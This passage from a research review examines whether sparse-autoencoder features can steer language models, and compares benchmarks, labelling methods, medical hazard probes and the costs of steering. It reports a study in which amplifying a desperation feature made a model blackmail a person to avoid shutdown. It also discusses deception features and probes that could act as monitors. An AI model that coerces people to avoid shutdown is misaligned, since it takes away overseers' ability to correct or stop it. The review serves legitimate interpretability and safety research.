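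The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored that feature's position from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so guessing would average 0.5. With only the activating texts, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the promoted words gave 0.446, and also adding the later connections gave 0.355. These numbers are rough because there were just ten groups, but they suggest that the information on a typical feature dashboard hardly helps to predict what a feature controls.

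The same study compared several features related to desperation in a scenario where an AI assistant can blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. Strengthening one of them made Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail the person. Strengthening the others did not, and they connected to later features for discussing desperation. Features labelled as deception could differ in the same way, with some involved in talking about lying and others in lying.

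### AxBench and the case against SAE steering

The largest early comparison of steering methods came from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*. They took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, the steered model had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its replies. Another language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

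$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

A reply that scores 0 on any of the three criteria gets 0 overall, so a steered reply that includes the concept but ignores the instruction gets 0. The researchers also measured how well each method detects the concept in text. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
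| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average vectors | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In the SAE rows, choosing the feature by how well it detected the concept in labelled examples raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered even less well than either kind of SAE feature, so poor steering despite good detection is not limited to SAEs. Marks and Tegmark's logistic-regression probe for truth had the same weakness.

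Bad labels may explain part of the SAEs' low score. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels lean towards single words and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the benchmark scores the feature on producing a concept it does not represent.

### How far the rebuttals go

Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark on Gemma 2 9B and kept only features with high output scores. They report a nearly threefold improvement over the published SAE results, but part of that came from the rerun, which gave higher scores even without filtering. Within the rerun, the strictest filter raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Filtering also left some concepts without a feature.

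In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal based on better labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They treated each SAE feature as a simple classifier that predicts a tag if it is active on enough of a post's tokens, and kept up to 50 of the best matches between features and tags for each forum. For several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench had reported for LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute, but it still scored below prompting.

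The comparison with LoRA is not direct, because the LoRA scores come from the original AxBench concepts. Tags such as "baseball" may be easier to work into a reply, and prompting also scored higher on them. The ratings of whether the concept was present give the rebuttal stronger support. SAE steering was far behind prompting on this measure with the old labels, but most of the gap disappeared with the new ones.

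Removing the output-score filter from Jørgensen and Hansen's method made only a modest difference. Features that predicted a tag well usually also steered the model towards it, which seems to contradict the AxBench result that better detectors are no better at steering. One likely reason is that AxBench fixes a concept and then looks for a feature, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen search many features and many tags and keep the pairs that fit best. A researcher studying falsehood has already fixed the concept, so the AxBench result is more relevant.

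Neither benchmark measures truth. A falsehood feature could score well on either just by making the model write about false claims.

### Readable labels and useful controls

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared whole dictionaries to test whether features with clear, accurate labels give better control than obscure ones. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured how well its automatic labels predicted feature activity and how well its features steered the model on AxBench.

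Kendall's tau between the SAEs' rankings on label quality and on steering was 0.30. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the SAE with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent or slightly negative among the densest.

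Wang and colleagues then selected the features whose amplification most changed how confidently the model predicted the next word. These features steered 53% better on average than those chosen by output score, and among them the link between labels and steering disappeared. A persuasive label is therefore weak grounds for expecting a feature to control the answer, though researchers still need labels to know what the feature represents. DeLeeuw and colleagues used labels to choose the deception features that failed to stop their model lying.

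Some researchers question whether finding causes requires an SAE. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons inside a model's layers describe its computations as sparsely as SAE features do. They use this result to trace which neurons cause a given output. Neurons are part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error, although a single neuron can still respond to several unrelated things. The result does not show whether neurons would steer a model towards true answers better than SAE features.

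### A wrong answer with the right one still marked

A feature unrelated to truth can also control whether an answer is true. Anthropic described an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku in an informal note from November 2025. The model correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions in a test, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question followed a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer.

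The researchers examined the model with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns features shared across layers. One of its features marks the correct option in ordinary multiple-choice questions. If the statement of intent had changed what the model represented as correct, this feature should have become stronger on the wrong option. It weakened overall but remained stronger on the correct option in 93% of cases.

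The failure came in the next step, where certain attention heads normally use this mark to carry the correct option forward to the answer. Under the stated intent, a refusal feature combined with features for harmful content to reduce those heads' attention to the correct option. In other texts, the refusal feature is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. Disturbing the model in a general way would be unlikely to restore so many correct answers.

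It is less clear whether this counts as deliberate deception. The model's score of 48.1% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that used its knowledge to avoid the right answer every time would score near zero. The model could also have scored 48.1% by avoiding the right answer on some questions and answering others honestly. But the researchers found that the two options received similar amounts of attention, which looks more like losing track of the right answer than avoiding it. Before its training as an assistant, the model still scored 100% with the same statements of intent.

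The correct-answer feature would be useful for detecting these wrong answers, even though suppressing a different feature fixes them. A monitor could check whether the model chooses the option where the correct-answer feature is strongest. The evidence covers only two-option questions, where the right answer appears in the prompt. An open-ended reply may have no equivalent token for the feature to mark.

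### A signal that did not correct medical errors

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a model's activity could make it recognise medical hazards it had missed. Of the 400 patient cases they used, 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144, but a linear probe on its activity separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98.

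The researchers trained an SAE on the same cases and found 3,695 features whose activity differed significantly between hazardous and harmless cases. They then fixed the top 20 features at their average strengths on the hazards the model had caught. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and disrupted none of the 65 correct detections, even when they doubled the strengths.

Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but their experiment was a weak test of SAEs. The SAE was trained on only about 63,000 tokens and was not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active on each token. Fixing 20 of those features may have been too small an edit to matter. Fixing random features had no effect either, so the experiment gives no evidence that this kind of edit could have changed any verdict.

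A direction built without an SAE did better. The researchers subtracted the model's average activity on missed hazards from its average on detected ones. A weak push along this direction corrected five missed hazards and disrupted five correct detections, about the same as a random direction. A push ten times as strong corrected 19 and disrupted four. These counts exclude harmless cases, where the same push could have caused false alarms. In a different model, built around thousands of labelled medical concepts, editing the relevant concepts worked no better than editing random ones.

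The gap between what the model represented and what it wrote is also smaller than it looks. The main analysis searched the replies for keywords and missed some that recommended urgent care in other words. With a better search, the share of hazards flagged rose from 45% to 73%. The probe's accuracy may also partly reflect how the dataset was built. Doctors wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the hazards, and the other half were real patient messages containing only 12. A probe that only told the two sources apart would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

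Basu and colleagues propose using the probe as a separate monitor that refers suspicious cases to a person. This would not require the probe's direction to control the model, but the probe would first have to perform well on cases from a single source.

### When a model recovers from steering

A feature can also alter a reply at first and then lose its influence. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* measured how often this happens when steering takes a model off topic. The researchers asked questions, such as how to calculate a probability, while adding the direction of an unrelated SAE feature at every token. When steered with a feature for body positions, Llama 3.3 70B started explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant answer, with a stray reference to optics.

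Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered replies, and 3.8% of all replies both restarted and improved. In four smaller Llama and Gemma models, fewer than 1% did so. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart. Holding the 26 features from the earlier search at zero reduced restarts in the large model by a quarter, to 5.5%, while removing random features did not reduce them.

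Much of this self-correction seems to be a reaction to the text already in the reply. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the off-topic opening of a steered reply, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for a steered model. This reaction can't explain all of it, because the steered model wrote better text after correcting itself naturally than when continuing an on-topic passage that the researchers had supplied. Telling the model to stop and get back on track whenever it strayed raised the share of replies with a restart to 31.7%.

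The experiment steered models off topic, not towards falsehood, so it does not show whether they would retract a false statement in the same way. If they did, a test that recorded only the first word of an answer would overstate how much a feature controls the full reply, while one that judged only the end of the reply might show no effect. However, the recovery rate of 3.8% is too low to account for most failures of steering.

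### What steering costs

Steering can damage unrelated abilities even when it produces the intended behaviour. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for features that would make Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. They individually tested the features that were active during a single refusal and kept the most effective one. The table shows the results of fixing that feature at two strengths.

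| Test | No steering | Strength 10 | Strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83% | 70% | 36% |
| TruthfulQA | 65% | 60% | 54% |

The model did not refuse any of the questions in the last three tests, so refusals cannot explain the lower scores. For comparison, a written instruction to consider safety raised refusals of harmful requests to 70% and left the MMLU score at 68%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be entangled with the model's general abilities.

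In AxBench, stronger steering made replies follow the instruction less well with every method tested, not only SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen defend SAE steering but call it an exercise in "controlled damage" that is more useful in research than in products.

Steering a feature can damage a model's abilities, which complicates any claim that the feature controls honesty. Strengthening a refusal feature cut Phi-3 Mini's TruthfulQA score by 11 points, although the feature had not been selected for any connection to lying. A similar loss of ability could explain part of the low score that Berg and colleagues obtained by amplifying deception features. Damage is a much less plausible explanation when correct answers rise to well above the guessing rate, as they did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.
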